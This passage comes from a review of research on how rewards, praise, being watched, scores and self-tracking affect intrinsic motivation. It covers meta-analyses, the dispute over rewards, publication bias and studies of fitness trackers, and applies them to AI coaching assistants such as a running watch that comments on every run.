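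The praise therefore seems to have prevented a loss, which only a comparison group could reveal. But the two groups differed from the start, and arts students seemed to respond differently from technical students. In Deci's 1972 experiments, praise raised the interest of men but not of women. The students also heard little feedback, and all of it was favourable, even when they failed.

Richard Ryan tested how the wording of feedback matters in *Control and information in the intrapersonal sphere* (1982). He asked 128 students to find figures hidden in drawings. Half received feedback on how they were doing, and half received feedback that pressed them to meet a standard. A coach could likewise tell the runner "you held an even pace" or "good, you ran as you should". Ryan also had half of the students give themselves the feedback, while the experimenter gave it to the rest. Afterwards he left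 each student alone with more puzzles and some magazines.

In Ryan's experiment, controlling feedback lowered students' interest in the puzzles, whether it came from the experimenter or from themselves. The experiment compared 64 people with 64 others, so it had a much better chance than Deci's of detecting a medium-sized effect. The result also casts doubt on a common defence of self-tracking, that a score cannot put pressure on people who look it up themselves. A runner who checks a pace chart and thinks "I should have done better" may be pressuring themselves as Ryan's students did.

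Ryan, Valerie Mims and Richard Koestner extended the test to tangible rewards in 1983, with 96 students who worked on puzzles. The experimenter was controlling when rewarding some students for good performance and less controlling with others. Deci and colleagues report that the controlling manner left students less interested. In the same experiment, praise raised interest only when the experimenter gave it as information. A friendly tone therefore isn't enough for an AI coach, since "Brilliant, now do it again on Thursday" is both warm and controlling.

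### Being watched

An always-on assistant also observes people, even when it makes no comment. Lepper and Greene tested the effect of observation in 1975 with 80 children aged four and five, who each tried a new activity in an individual session. Some knew beforehand that they would earn a chance to play with very attractive toys, and the rest learned this only afterwards. The researchers told some children in each group that a television camera would monitor them.

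Two weeks later, the researchers unobtrusively measured the children's interest in the activity in their own classrooms. Children who had expected the reward showed less interest than those who had not. Children who had been on camera also showed less interest than those who had not been, although being filmed involved no reward or demands. The delay makes this evidence more persuasive than a same-day result, and the classroom had none of the pressure of the original session.

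In another experiment, people built a model while observed by a person, by a camera, or not at all. They then waited in a room with the materials while researchers secretly recorded how long they kept building. Those who had been observed spent less time building, and it made no difference whether the observation was by a person or a camera. This suggests that the effect doesn't require anyone to be physically present. But people usually assume that somebody is behind a camera, and they may not assume this about a watch that processes their heart rate.

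Observation and judgment are also hard to separate, because people who are being watched may expect to be judged. In two experiments on creativity, researchers told some undergraduates that experts would evaluate their work and told others that nobody would. They also varied whether other people were present, and in one experiment some students thought someone was watching them. Expecting evaluation consistently and strongly reduced the creativity of the students' work. An assistant that only records runs may therefore affect a runner differently from one that also delivers a review every night, because the runner may already be wondering about the review during the run.

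### Attempts to repeat the results

Behaviourists blamed Deci's results on flaws in his methods. Ryan and colleagues reply that other researchers later found the undermining effect with different tasks, rewards and age groups. That is useful support, but researchers who change the task and the reward can more easily explain away a failure to find the effect than those who repeat an experiment exactly.

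One team repeated Deci's paid-puzzle experiment directly, again with 24 undergraduates. Both groups spent less time on the puzzles as the study went on, individuals varied widely, and the results did not support the overjustification effect. Both studies were so small that either result could easily be due to chance, so both are weak evidence on whether the effect exists. In 1975, Feingold and Mahoney also found no loss of interest among children who had earned tokens for a play activity.

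The disagreement is partly between disciplines. Carreau (2018) observes that cognitive and developmental psychologists frequently find the effect, while behavioural psychologists rarely do. The two groups tend to use different methods, so their participants have received different amounts of reward, at different rates, by the time researchers test their interest. A runner who has received daily AI comments for a year has a much longer history of feedback than any student in Deci's laboratory. If that history determines whether the effect appears, results from a single session could be a poor guide to the effects of AI feedback.

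### From one session to a year of feedback

If researchers assign people to conditions at random and the sample is large enough, they can conclude that a promised reward, a tone of voice or a camera caused a difference in interest. Records from an app alone can't show this, because people who get more reminders may be those who were already losing interest.

These experiments were controlled, but exposure was brief. Deci's newspaper team received payments for three weeks, and most of the other participants had one or a few sessions. Lepper and Greene waited two weeks before measuring interest, but the children had been on camera only once. Repetition could worsen the harm if the runner comes to expect praise and run for it, or could equally end it if the runner stops reading the comments. Longer reward schemes outside the laboratory do not always reduce motivation. A study of Book It!, a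 programme in which Pizza Hut rewards children for reading, found that taking part neither raised nor lowered their motivation to read.

Most of the activities also meant little to the participants. Students had no history with Soma, and Lepper and Greene chose an activity that was new to the children. Both self-perception theory and the signalling model imply that a newcomer is easier to discourage than someone who has run for ten years. The blood donors are the main exception, because giving blood expresses a value that many people hold before anyone offers to pay them.

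Finally, the participants had not asked for the feedback. Even the students who gave themselves feedback in Ryan's experiment did so because he had assigned them to. The runner, by contrast, bought the watch and could switch off its comments. Having a choice may matter a good deal. Ryan and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which children aged four to six ate more vegetables when they could choose which one to eat. The researchers took this as a sign of greater intrinsic motivation, though children may eat more of a vegetable just because they prefer it that day. A fairer test of AI coaching would recruit people who already want an AI coach, give one to a random half of them immediately and make the others wait.

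## What the meta-analyses find and why they disagree

Many of the experiments on rewards were too small to settle much on their own, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. They collect all the comparable experiments they can find and average the effect sizes, usually giving more weight to larger experiments.

Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) and concluded that many rewards crowd out interest. Five years earlier, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had found almost no harm in a meta-analysis of largely the same experiments.

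### Effects by type of reward

Deci, Koestner and Ryan included an experiment only if the activity was at least moderately interesting, the researchers measured motivation after the reward had clearly ended, and a suitable comparison group did not get the reward. Of the 128 experiments, 101 used the free-choice measure and 84 asked people how interesting they found the activity. In the table, a positive *d* means that the rewarded group showed more interest than the comparison group. The running-app examples are only illustrations.

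| What people received | Equivalent in a running app | Free choice (*d*) | Reported interest (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | "You held an even pace" | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Unexpected reward | A surprise badge | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Reward unrelated to doing the task | A discount for signing up | −0.14 | +0.21 |
| Reward for engaging in the task | A badge for going on any run | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Reward for completing the task | A badge for finishing a set route | −0.36 | −0.17 |
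| Reward for performing well | A badge for beating a target pace | −0.28 | −0.01 |

The second and third rows show no reliable effect on either measure, and neither does the last figure for reported interest. In their 2001 summary, Deci and colleagues leave out one outlying study and give −0.44 instead of −0.36 for rewards for completing a task. They count trophies and "good player" awards as tangible rewards, along with money, so a badge belongs in the lower rows.

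A *d* of −0.40 means that a randomly chosen person who wasn't rewarded for taking part has about a 61% chance of spending longer on the activity in the free period than a randomly chosen person who was. If the standard deviation is two minutes, as in the earlier treadmill example, the rewarded group spends 48 seconds less on average. For praise, a *d* of +0.33 means that the praised person has about a 59% chance of spending longer, and the praised group spends 40 seconds more on average. These percentages assume that the times follow a bell curve, which free-choice times often don't.

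Across all tangible rewards, the effect was much larger on what people freely chose to do (−0.34) than on the interest they reported (−0.07). Disappointment that the reward was over might explain some of this, but it should fade with time. When Deci and colleagues grouped the experiments on children by how long the researchers waited before measuring free choice, the effect was between −0.40 and −0.53 in every group and, if anything, strongest after a week or more.

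Rewards for taking part also reduced free choice more in children (−0.43) than in college students (−0.21). Praise raised students' free choice by 0.43, but its effect on children, 0.11, was too small to distinguish from zero. All the participants in the 128 experiments were either children or undergraduates, so the student figures are the better guide to an adult with a running watch, though still a rough one.

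### Controlling praise and disappointing results

The effect of praise depends heavily on how it is given, which the average doesn't show. Five studies compared praise given as information with praise given in a controlling way, such as "good, you ran as you should" in the earlier example. Informational praise raised free choice by 0.66, while controlling praise lowered it by 0.44. The sizes are uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for controlling praise runs from −0.82 to −0.07), but the two kinds of praise clearly had opposite effects, as cognitive evaluation theory predicts.

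The effect of rewards for good performance also varied with whether everyone received the full reward. In most of these experiments everyone did, as if they had all done very well, and the effect on free choice was only −0.15 compared with people who received neither reward nor feedback. In six studies, at least some participants received less than the full reward, and the effect was −0.88, the largest in the meta-analysis. With an effect of that size, an unrewarded person would have about a 73% chance of spending longer on the activity than a rewarded one.

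Deci and colleagues consider the six studies more realistic. If an app gives a badge only to the fastest fifth of its users each week, the rest learn that they were not fast enough. Experiments in which everybody wins therefore probably underestimate the harm that competitive rewards do outside the laboratory.

However, the −0.88 combines the effect of the reward with the effect of learning that one did badly. Three other studies separated them. In one, David Rosenfield and colleagues gave people a small reward for scoring in the bottom 15%, and gave a comparison group the same bad news with no reward. Across the three studies, adding the reward made almost no difference (*d* = −0.03). This suggests that the bad news caused much of the harm, though three studies are too few to establish it. If so, removing an app's badges but keeping its scores may not help a slow runner much.

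### The dispute with Cameron and Pierce

Cameron and Pierce (1994) concluded that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. They said teachers had no reason to resist incentive schemes, and recommended abandoning cognitive evaluation theory. Three critical commentaries followed in 1996. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, replied that rewards did harm only under "a highly restricted set of conditions" that are easy to avoid. Eisenberger and Cameron (1996), in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, drew the same conclusion from 25 years of research.

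Some of the disagreement is about whether an overall average is meaningful. Deci and colleagues calculated one for comparison, and it was −0.24 for free choice and +0.04 for reported interest. They regard it as almost meaningless because it depends on how many studies of each type of reward are in the pool. In their data, praise has an effect of +0.33 on free choice and tangible rewards have an effect of −0.34, so a pool with equal numbers of each would average about zero.

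The two teams also pooled different results. Cameron and Pierce excluded all doctoral dissertations and, according to Deci and colleagues, several published experiments for no apparent reason. Cameron and Pierce also discarded about 20% of the effects as outliers, compared with 4% in the later meta-analysis. And they included some measurements taken while the reward was still available, when people may have been acting partly to get it.

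The choice of comparison group also mattered. In a 1976 experiment by Rosemarie Anderson and colleagues, one group of unrewarded children sat with an experimenter who avoided eye contact and ignored their attempts to interact. Anderson's team described this as uncomfortable, even painful, for the children and the experimenter, and these children later showed much less interest in the activity than any other group. Cameron and Pierce compared the rewarded children with this group, which made the reward look less harmful. Deci and colleagues used another unrewarded group, which Anderson's team had recommended. Deci and colleagues aren't neutral judges of such choices because they are a party to the dispute, but they published a list of every study and every difference in coding so that others could check their work.

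Cameron and Pierce combined interesting and dull tasks, while Deci and colleagues left dull tasks out of their main analysis. This difference explains less of the disagreement than one might expect, because every harmful effect on free choice remained when Deci and colleagues put the dull tasks back in. Within individual studies, however, the kind of task makes a large difference. In the eleven studies that measured free choice for both kinds, tangible rewards had an effect of −0.68 on the interesting tasks and +0.18 on the dull ones, though the second figure is not reliably different from zero.

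By 1999, the dispute had narrowed to rewards for meeting a standard. In *Effects of reward on intrinsic motivation*, Eisenberger and colleagues (1999) argued that a reward's effect depends on what people must do to earn it, and that rewards increase people's sense of self-determination. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in *The undermining effect is a reality after all* that this argument confused control over a reward with self-determination. A person can believe that their actions control whether they get a reward, yet feel that the reward is what makes them act. A runner who earns a badge for every run controls whether they get one, but may still feel that they are running for the badge.

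The reply accepts one new finding from the other side, based on six studies. When people know that someone will judge their performance by high standards, those who get no reward are less intrinsically motivated than those who get one. This is hard to reconcile with the view that rewards are the only problem. People who use a demanding assistant that offers no rewards are in the same position as the less motivated group.

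Cameron and Pierce published a further meta-analysis with Banko in 2001. Gear (2007) summarises its results in *Learned Industriousness and Intrinsic Motivation*, a doctoral thesis that Cameron and Pierce supervised. On interesting tasks, rewards reduced motivation when they signalled failure or were only loosely tied to how well people did, but increased it when people earned them by meeting or beating a definite standard. Rewards also increased motivation on dull tasks, and praise increased it on both kinds of task.

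Both sides accept that a reward simply for taking part in an enjoyable activity can reduce interest in it, that a reward which tells people they did badly reduces interest more, and that praise usually increases it. They disagree about people who earn a full reward by meeting a clear standard. Deci and colleagues find that these people lose a little interest, while the other side finds that they gain interest.

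Gear's own experiment supports the other side. She gave 162 undergraduates spot-the-difference puzzles and paid some of them. Afterwards, paid students spent more free time on the puzzles than unpaid students if the puzzles were difficult, and less if they were easy. Gear explains this with Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness, in which people come to find effort rewarding after earning rewards for working hard. Cognitive evaluation theory might explain it too, since payment for a hard puzzle is better evidence of skill than payment for an easy one. On either explanation, a badge for a runner's first ten kilometres should do less harm than one for opening the app.

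### Performance while the incentive lasts

None of these figures measure whether rewards improve performance. An incentive could get someone to run more this month but leave them less keen to run next month. It could also have no effect on how much they run or how interested they are. Research on performance mostly measures what people do while the incentive is in place, not afterwards.

*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled 183 samples, with 212,468 people, from schools, workplaces and physical activities. More intrinsically motivated people performed better, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.45, whether or not they had incentives. Squaring the correlations shows that intrinsic motivation accounts for about 4% to 20% of the differences in performance. Cerasoli and colleagues accept that performance probably affects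 motivation too, since doing well at something makes it more enjoyable.

They found that intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance when an incentive depended directly on performance, and they describe this as a form of "crowding out". Crowding out in this sense doesn't require anyone to lose interest. Suppose one person loves running and another finds it tedious. If someone pays both of them well for every kilometre, they may run similar distances, so that enjoyment no longer predicts how far they go, even if the first runner loves running as much as ever.

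Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of performance better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted quantity. In the case of the Sunday call, an assistant can count calls and minutes much more easily than it can judge whether the conversation was good. An incentive based on minutes might well produce more of them, but the runner's own interest in talking to their sister probably matters more to how well the two of them talk.

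Economists have found surprisingly little benefit from paying people to perform. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in economics journals, covering school grades, blood donation, games and work. The studies measured performance in many different ways, so the team converted each result to a partial correlation:

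*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

Here *t* is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and *df*, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations. A result with *t* = 2 and *df* = 100 has a partial correlation of about 0.20. After corrections for publication bias, the estimates from field experiments were zero or tiny. Laboratory experiments gave an average of 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.14.

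Payment could affect motivation even if performance hardly changes, because money may add one reason to act while weakening another. But crowding out should mainly affect interesting tasks, and Cala and colleagues found almost no effect of payment on dull tasks either. They suggest that some participants may enjoy tasks that researchers class as dull, or that thinking about the money distracts people from the work. An earlier meta-analysis by Antoinette Weibel and colleagues found that financial incentives reduced performance on interesting tasks, but it did not correct for publication bias.

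### Publication bias

Publication bias arises when striking or expected results are more likely to be published than others. Cala and colleagues think researchers often cause it without meaning to cheat, by trying other measures or subsets of the data until a plausible result appears.

The bias leaves a trace that statisticians can look for. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, an estimate has to be about twice its standard error. A large study with a standard error of 0.05 needs an estimate of only 0.10, while a small study with a standard error of 0.20 needs 0.40. If significant results are more likely to appear in print, the small studies in print will report larger effects. In its simplest form, the correction fits a straight line to the published results:

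estimate = corrected average + slope × standard error

A slope far from zero is a sign of bias. The corrected average is what the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, one with a standard error of zero. Cala and colleagues found a clear positive slope and a corrected average close to zero. They got similar results with several methods that don't assume a straight line.

Many economists expected to find that payment helps, and the bias in their field exaggerated its benefits. Psychologists who study intrinsic motivation have often expected harm, so bias in their field could exaggerate it. Cala and colleagues say that none of the psychological meta-analyses corrected for this bias, and their list includes work from both sides of the dispute over rewards.

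Small samples make this a serious concern. Cala and colleagues cite a survey of 82 papers on related questions in which the median experiment had 15 people in each condition. With two groups of that size, a result is significant only if *d* is at least about 0.75. That is nearly twice the average effect of rewards for taking part, so an experiment that found exactly the average effect would not reach significance.

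Deci and colleagues included dissertations, which universities accept whatever the result, and entered an effect of zero whenever a study did not report enough data to calculate one. Both steps should limit exaggeration, but Cala and colleagues argue that adding unpublished work generally does little to reduce bias. The true effect of rewards for taking part may therefore be noticeably closer to zero than −0.40. The contrast between informational and controlling praise is harder to explain by bias alone, since both effects came from the same few studies, but it is also what the researchers' theory predicted.

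### Conservation payments and the withdrawal test

A recent meta-analysis covers activities that people value for reasons other than fun, such as conservation. Governments and charities sometimes pay farmers, fishers or forest users to protect the land or water they depend on. Critics worry that people who once looked after a forest because they cared about it will stop when the payments end.

*Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) pooled experiments in which 2,894 real resource users made 44,540 decisions about conservation. On average, payments increased conservation, and it did not fall below its earlier level after they ended. Payments worked better when local users benefited from conservation than when outsiders did, but there was no sign of crowding out in either case after payments ended.

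This is reassuring for the Sunday call, which is more like looking after a forest than solving a puzzle. But the participants were making decisions in an experiment, and fifteen decisions can't reproduce years of payment. Vorlaufer and colleagues say that problems with the existing designs limit how widely the results apply. The experiments also tracked people's behaviour rather than their reasons for it.

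### From prizes to an assistant's comments

Most of this literature is about money and prizes, but an AI assistant mainly gives words and scores. The closest estimate for its compliments is the +0.33 for praise, or +0.43 for students. These figures may be too high for an assistant that comments every day, because praise in experiments is usually unexpected, as Deci and colleagues point out.

How praise is given probably matters more than how much is given. A company that sells coaching wants its users to run again, so it has a reason to make its software follow every compliment with a new target. The difference between +0.66 and −0.44 suggests that such a demand could reverse the effect of praise. However, those figures come from only five studies in which people gave the praise, and users may not feel the same pressure from software.

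The evidence on badges and streaks is more direct, because the experiments included symbolic awards. For an adult who earns a badge just for going out, the best available estimate is the −0.21 found for students, which is not corrected for publication bias. This effect is small. In the treadmill example, it would amount to about 25 seconds less in a free period.

Scores are the hardest kind of feedback to judge. On most days, a sleep score such as 71 out of 100 shows users that they fell short, and it is neither praise nor a prize. The studies of partial rewards and of high standards both suggest that this kind of message can reduce interest even when nothing is at stake. But participants in those studies had not asked to be evaluated, and people who track their own sleep may want to know about a bad night.

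The distinction between interesting and dull tasks should also affect how researchers test AI coaches. In the studies that compared both kinds of task, tangible rewards had a large negative effect on motivation for interesting tasks and perhaps a slight positive effect for dull ones. Someone who loves running therefore has much more interest to lose than someone who has always disliked it, whom a coach might even help. If a trial recruits mostly reluctant runners, it could report no average harm while the few enthusiasts in it lose interest. Researchers should ask people how much they enjoy running before the trial starts, and report results separately for those who enjoy it and those who don't.

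## What self-tracking studies show

Most of the experiments in those meta-analyses attached a reward or praise to an activity. A running watch can simply count, without offering either. If only incentives and judgments crowd out interest, counting should not reduce it. *The hidden cost of personal quantification* (Etkin, 2016) tested whether counting alone makes an activity less enjoyable.

### Counting without a reward

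*Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments by Duke professor Jordan Etkin in which people coloured, walked or read. Some could see how much they had done and others could not, and nobody had an incentive to do more. In the first experiment, 105 students coloured simple shapes for ten minutes. Those who saw a running count of their finished shapes coloured more of them, but they enjoyed it less and coloured less creatively.

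Two experiments on walking come closer to everyday tracking. In one, 95 students spent a day recording their thoughts while they walked. Etkin offered some of them a pedometer and told them to check it regularly, and all but four accepted. The others wore a pedometer with its display taped shut and believed they were testing whether it was comfortable. The students who could see their step counts walked farther but enjoyed walking less.

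In the other walking experiment, researchers told some of the 100 participants to check the pedometer only if they wanted to, and 71% of them later said they had checked it regularly. Again, people who could see their steps walked farther and enjoyed it less. They also said walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

These results partly answer the objection that participants in the older experiments had not asked for feedback, because nearly everyone took the pedometer and most looked at it without being told to. But accepting a free pedometer for one day is a much weaker sign of wanting to be tracked than buying a watch.

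The reading experiments also tested what happened once the counting stopped. In one, 236 people read for eight minutes, some with a page count, and then for two more minutes without it. Those who had seen the count read less in the last two minutes. In another, half of 66 people could check how much they had read by moving the cursor to a corner of the screen. They read more pages in eight minutes than the other half, but were less likely to continue when they had the choice. That choice resembles the free-choice measure, although the readers had no particular reason to think that nobody was checking. Some of those who could check may also have stopped because they had read more and were tired or had read enough.

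A page count made reading feel more like work and less enjoyable, except among people who had heard that reading was useful. Etkin tested this by having 310 people read for eight minutes. She told some beforehand that reading was fun, told others that it was useful and educational, and told the rest nothing about it. Simple distraction doesn't seem to explain the drop in enjoyment. In the experiment with 236 people, some had to remember an eight-digit number while they read. They read less, but their enjoyment didn't fall. Etkin concludes that a count draws attention to output, much as Condry and Chambers argued that rewards do.

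By this reasoning, counting minutes might harm the Sunday call less than counting kilometres harms the run, although reading for instruction is not much like phoning someone out of care.

### A challenge from keen cyclists

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of Etkin's experiments, successful or failed. The most detailed challenge is *Hidden in Plain Sight* by Flora and Brown (2021), who work in behaviour analysis, a field that depends on measuring what people do. They object that Etkin had to pay people to take part, that most tasks lasted ten minutes or less, and that average ratings of enjoyment and interest were mostly between 4 and 5 out of 7. Her participants may therefore have had little interest to lose.

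Flora and Brown's point about payment is weak. Etkin paid people whether or not they saw a count, so pay can't explain the difference between the groups. Their point that the groups overlapped a good deal is stronger. In several cases, the standard deviation within each group was more than twice the difference between the group averages (*d* < 0.5), so many people who saw a count must have enjoyed themselves more than many who didn't.

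Flora and Brown also surveyed 34 enthusiasts, 16 at a cycling camp in Mallorca and 18 from a triathlon club in Ohio. All but two used a bike computer. Asked on seven-point scales whether the computer made cycling more enjoyable, the campers averaged 4.9 and the triathletes 6.0. Flora and Brown say this refutes the claim that measurement undermines enjoyment, but the survey can't refute it because it would have missed anyone who had given up cycling after years of watching the numbers. But the campers had been exercising for an average of 33 years, so their answers fit self-perception theory and the signalling model, which both predict that long experience protects people.

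### What the reviews of trackers leave out

There is much more evidence that trackers make people more active. *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health* (Ferguson, Olds and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 39 existing reviews, with 163,992 participants in total. On average, people with trackers took about 1,800 more steps a day, walked for about 40 minutes longer and lost about a kilogram.

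The step figure may be too high for a modern watch. Only one review gave a figure for consumer trackers alone, and it found 951 extra steps a day (95% confidence interval 476 to 1,425). Two reviews of pedometers found 1,822 and 2,491. The gain also seems to shrink with time. One review found 1,127 extra steps a day after four to six months, but 494 in follow-ups of up to four years.

Ferguson and colleagues had critically low confidence in 34 of the 39 reviews, often because the reviewers had not reported their full search strategy or listed the studies they excluded. But the three reviews rated moderate or high gave similar results, so it is reasonable to believe that trackers increase activity.

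Ferguson and colleagues do not list enjoyment or motivation among their outcomes, so someone who walks an extra mile out of guilt counts as the same success as someone who has come to love walking. They did find that trackers hardly affected quality of life, but there were few studies on pain, disability, mood and emotional wellbeing. A later umbrella review by Palese, Dell'Isola and colleagues, with searches up to February 2023, also set out to study behaviour, specifically activity and sedentary time.

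### Trackers and reasons for exercising

For *The Motivational Impact of Wearable Healthy Lifestyle Technologies*, Kerner and Goodyear (2017) gave Fitbits to 84 pupils aged 13 and 14 at two schools in the United Kingdom and measured their motivation to be active. After eight weeks, average autonomous motivation had fallen from 3.00 to 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4 (*d* ≈ −0.32), although the researchers had expected motivation to improve. Amotivation, which means having no reason to be active, rose from 0.13 to 0.48, still near the bottom of the scale. Most of the fall in autonomous motivation was among boys, whose average dropped by 0.39, compared with 0.08 for girls.

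The measure of autonomous motivation combined enjoyment with reasons such as valuing the benefits of exercise, so it doesn't show which of these the pupils lost. In group interviews, pupils described pressure from the Fitbit's standard target of 10,000 steps and from contests with friends. One used to walk up and down the corridor before bed "because I couldn't let someone else beat me". Yet scores for controlled motivation barely changed, from 1.02 to 1.06. The pressure may have faded before the second questionnaire, since pupils said they grew bored with the Fitbit after about four weeks.

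The main weakness of Kerner and Goodyear's study is that it had no comparison group, so the pupils' motivation might have fallen over those weeks anyway. It also lacked reliable records of how active the pupils were. A later study, *Health wearables in adolescents*, found similar changes in motivation, but they were not statistically significant. After wearing the Fitbit, pupils in that study did less moderate to vigorous activity and were more satisfied with their bodies. Teenagers who receive a tracker at school may therefore respond differently from adults who join a health trial.

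*Health wearables in adolescents* cites a 2016 study by Brice and colleagues in which 42 adults said they enjoyed exercise more after eight weeks with a Nike FuelBand. In *Living by the numbers*, Pettinico and Milne (2017) report that quantification increases motivation in several areas of life, though age limits the effect. But they studied how motivated people expected to be at the start, which is weak evidence of how motivated they would be after a year of daily numbers.

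*It's like a toxic relationship* (Humphreys, Jensen and Gluchowski, 2026) describes more mixed findings. Jung and Kang found that tracking fitness data was associated with a stronger sense of autonomy, which in turn was associated with more enjoyment. They attribute this to users' control over the device and their data. Nuss and Li found that current users scored highly on both introjected reasons, such as avoiding guilt, and integrated ones. They also noted that rewards and feedback from the device could weaken autonomous motivation among former users. Steel found that users moved from autonomous towards introjected motivation.

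These findings need not conflict. A runner might buy a watch because fitness matters to them, enjoy choosing their own goals, and later go running to avoid a bad weekly report. A survey in the first month would show more autonomy, while a longer study would show more guilt.

*Association between the use of fitness trackers, perfectionism, motivation and anxiety* (Huguet-López, Trujillo Barberá and López-Mora, 2026) compared 84 athletes who used trackers with 36 who didn't. Most were amateur endurance athletes who trained almost five days a week. The groups did not differ significantly on any of seven scales of motivation, including three for intrinsic motivation and one for introjected regulation. Tracker users also had lower personal standards and worried less about mistakes, the opposite of what one would expect if trackers made people perfectionists.

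However, a comparison of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference as large as the fall among Kerner and Goodyear's pupils. Huguet-López and colleagues also recruited people by asking athletes to pass on a link, and questioned them only once. Athletes who were already relaxed may have been more willing to wear a tracker.

### When the watch comes off

The best test of dependence would be to take trackers away from a random half of long-term users and follow both halves for months. Etkin's experiment included a very small version of this, with two minutes of uncounted reading. The rest of the evidence is mostly what users and former users say about stopping.

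Humphreys and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had worn a tracker for between six months and seven years. Several were afraid of being without it. One said they would cry, and another felt sick at the thought of exercising without the watch. A third felt there was no point in taking steps while it was off, "because they don't count", despite knowing that an unrecorded walk was the same as a recorded one.

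Some of them protected the record at the expense of what it was supposed to measure. One took the watch off before late nights to keep the sleep graph looking good. After forgetting to wear it on a bad night, this user was almost relieved that there would be no telling-off in the morning. *Living well?*, a study of posts on X about fitness apps, found people who wanted to skip logging their food or enter false figures. This is close to what Nguyen calls application capture, except that these people know the record is wrong.

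One person in the interviews, however, had decided to stop judging exercise by the watch, and another said its data corrected harsh thoughts about their own fitness. The interviewers prompted people to describe conflicts and included only current users. None of the 11 had deliberately taken a break from tracking, so their fears about taking one were predictions.

People who cut back on tracking sometimes feel better. In *Chasing Shadows* (2026), neurodivergent people who tracked aspects of their lives said they felt a duty to keep up, and relief when they removed items from their lists. They dropped only some items, which may be easier than giving up tracking altogether.

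A tracker may continue to influence people after they stop using it. *Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps* (Epstein, Caraway and colleagues, 2016) examined how the design of tracking tools continued to affect people who had stopped tracking. One person interviewed by Humphreys and colleagues said they could not unlearn what they had learned from the watch about alcohol and sleep. A runner who has checked their pace for years may be able to estimate it, and feel bad about it, without a watch. Researchers who withdraw feedback for only a few days could therefore mistake its lingering effects for a lasting change in the person's own reasons.

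A broken streak is a different kind of test because the feedback continues but becomes bad news. Suppose a runner misses a day after an app has counted 200 in a row, then gives up for a month. They might have been running mainly for the streak, or they might still love running but feel discouraged by the zero on the screen. To tell these apart, researchers could hide the counter from some users before they miss a day. If those users also stop running, seeing the zero can't be the main cause.

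### Who wears a tracker, and for how long

Comparisons between people with and without trackers are hard to interpret because people choose what to track. *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification* (Pan, Reiff and Etkin, 2024) used surveys, field data and experiments, with 8,101 observations or participants in total, and found that people prefer to track behaviour they consider important and controllable. Someone who buys a running watch therefore probably cared about running already, and may seem more motivated than other people even if the watch has slightly reduced their interest.

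Dropout then removes many of the people whom tracking did not suit. In *Adoption, acceptability and sustained use of digital interventions to promote physical activity*, Manskow, Sagelv and colleagues (2024) gave trackers to 183 inactive adults in northern Norway. After a year, 109 of them answered questions about using the tracker and its activity score. Of these, 98 had used them and 77 still did. Manskow and colleagues report this as sustained use of 78.6%, but the share of everyone who started could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the 74 who didn't answer were still using the tracker, to 83%, if all of them were. We also don't know whether those 74 people enjoyed being active.

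Interviews with people who finish a trial also leave out those who quit. In *Older adults' experiences of using a wearable activity tracker*, Brickwood, Williams and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people with an average age of 74 who had completed a year with a tracker and weekly text messages from an exercise professional. Sixteen described the tracker in words such as "encouraging" or "good". One woman, whose health had declined until she could walk only with somebody beside her, said her falling step count made her more depressed but also pushed her to try a little harder. Someone in her position who found the count unbearable would probably have left the trial before the interviews.

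Selection can exaggerate harm as well. For *The double-edged sword of self-tracking*, Werner and Bischof (2024) interviewed 13 ambitious amateur athletes and identified 16 sources of stress, including fixation on data and conflicts between the data and how the body felt. Their study was designed to find stress, so it can show how tracking goes wrong but not how often. The same is true of the interviews by Humphreys and colleagues.

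Novelty can make short studies overstate both the benefits and the harms of self-tracking. Kerner and Goodyear's pupils said they were more active in the first few weeks, but they then lost interest in the Fitbit. A one-month trial would have missed their loss of interest. Novelty could also explain some of the harm in Etkin's experiments. People who see a page count for the first time may find it distracting or oddly official, but after a month they might hardly notice it.

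### More activity with less enjoyment

The extra steps that Ferguson and colleagues found are compatible with the loss of enjoyment in Etkin's experiments. A hypothetical runner might go out three times a week for pleasure. A new watch gives them a reason for two more runs, but it also makes running less enjoyable, so they would now go only twice for pleasure. They run four times a week while wearing it, and a trial would report one extra run. If they then stopped wearing it and nothing else kept them going, they would run twice a week, one run fewer than at the start. A study has to measure running both with and without the watch to detect this pattern.

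Average enjoyment can also fall without any crowding out. Imagine someone who takes a 30-minute walk every evening and rates it 6 out of 7. To reach a step target, they add 15 minutes of pacing around the kitchen, which they rate 2. Their average rating is now

(30 × 6 + 15 × 2) / 45 ≈ 4.7

although the evening walk is as pleasant as ever. They have simply added a dull activity to an enjoyable one. People really do this, since one of the users whom Humphreys and colleagues interviewed walked around the kitchen to add steps.

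In Etkin's walking experiments, people who could see their count walked farther, so their average enjoyment may have fallen because they included less pleasant walks. In the reading and colouring experiments, everyone had the same amount of time, so nobody could add a dull extra session, although people did work faster. The readers' reluctance to continue is also better evidence of lost interest than a lower average rating. To test this explanation for walking, researchers could ask people to rate the same evening walk before and after they start wearing a tracker.

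## Experiments in which AI judges people's work or conduct

People with a step counter judge the numbers themselves, but an AI assistant can tell them that a run was disappointing or a phone call too short. Researchers have begun to test how people respond to such judgments. They usually tell some participants that an AI will judge their work and others that a person will, then compare the two groups. This shows whether people respond differently to an AI judge than to a human one, but not how AI judgment compares with no judgment, which someone deciding whether to switch on an assistant would want to know.

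### Volunteers who wrote for a food bank

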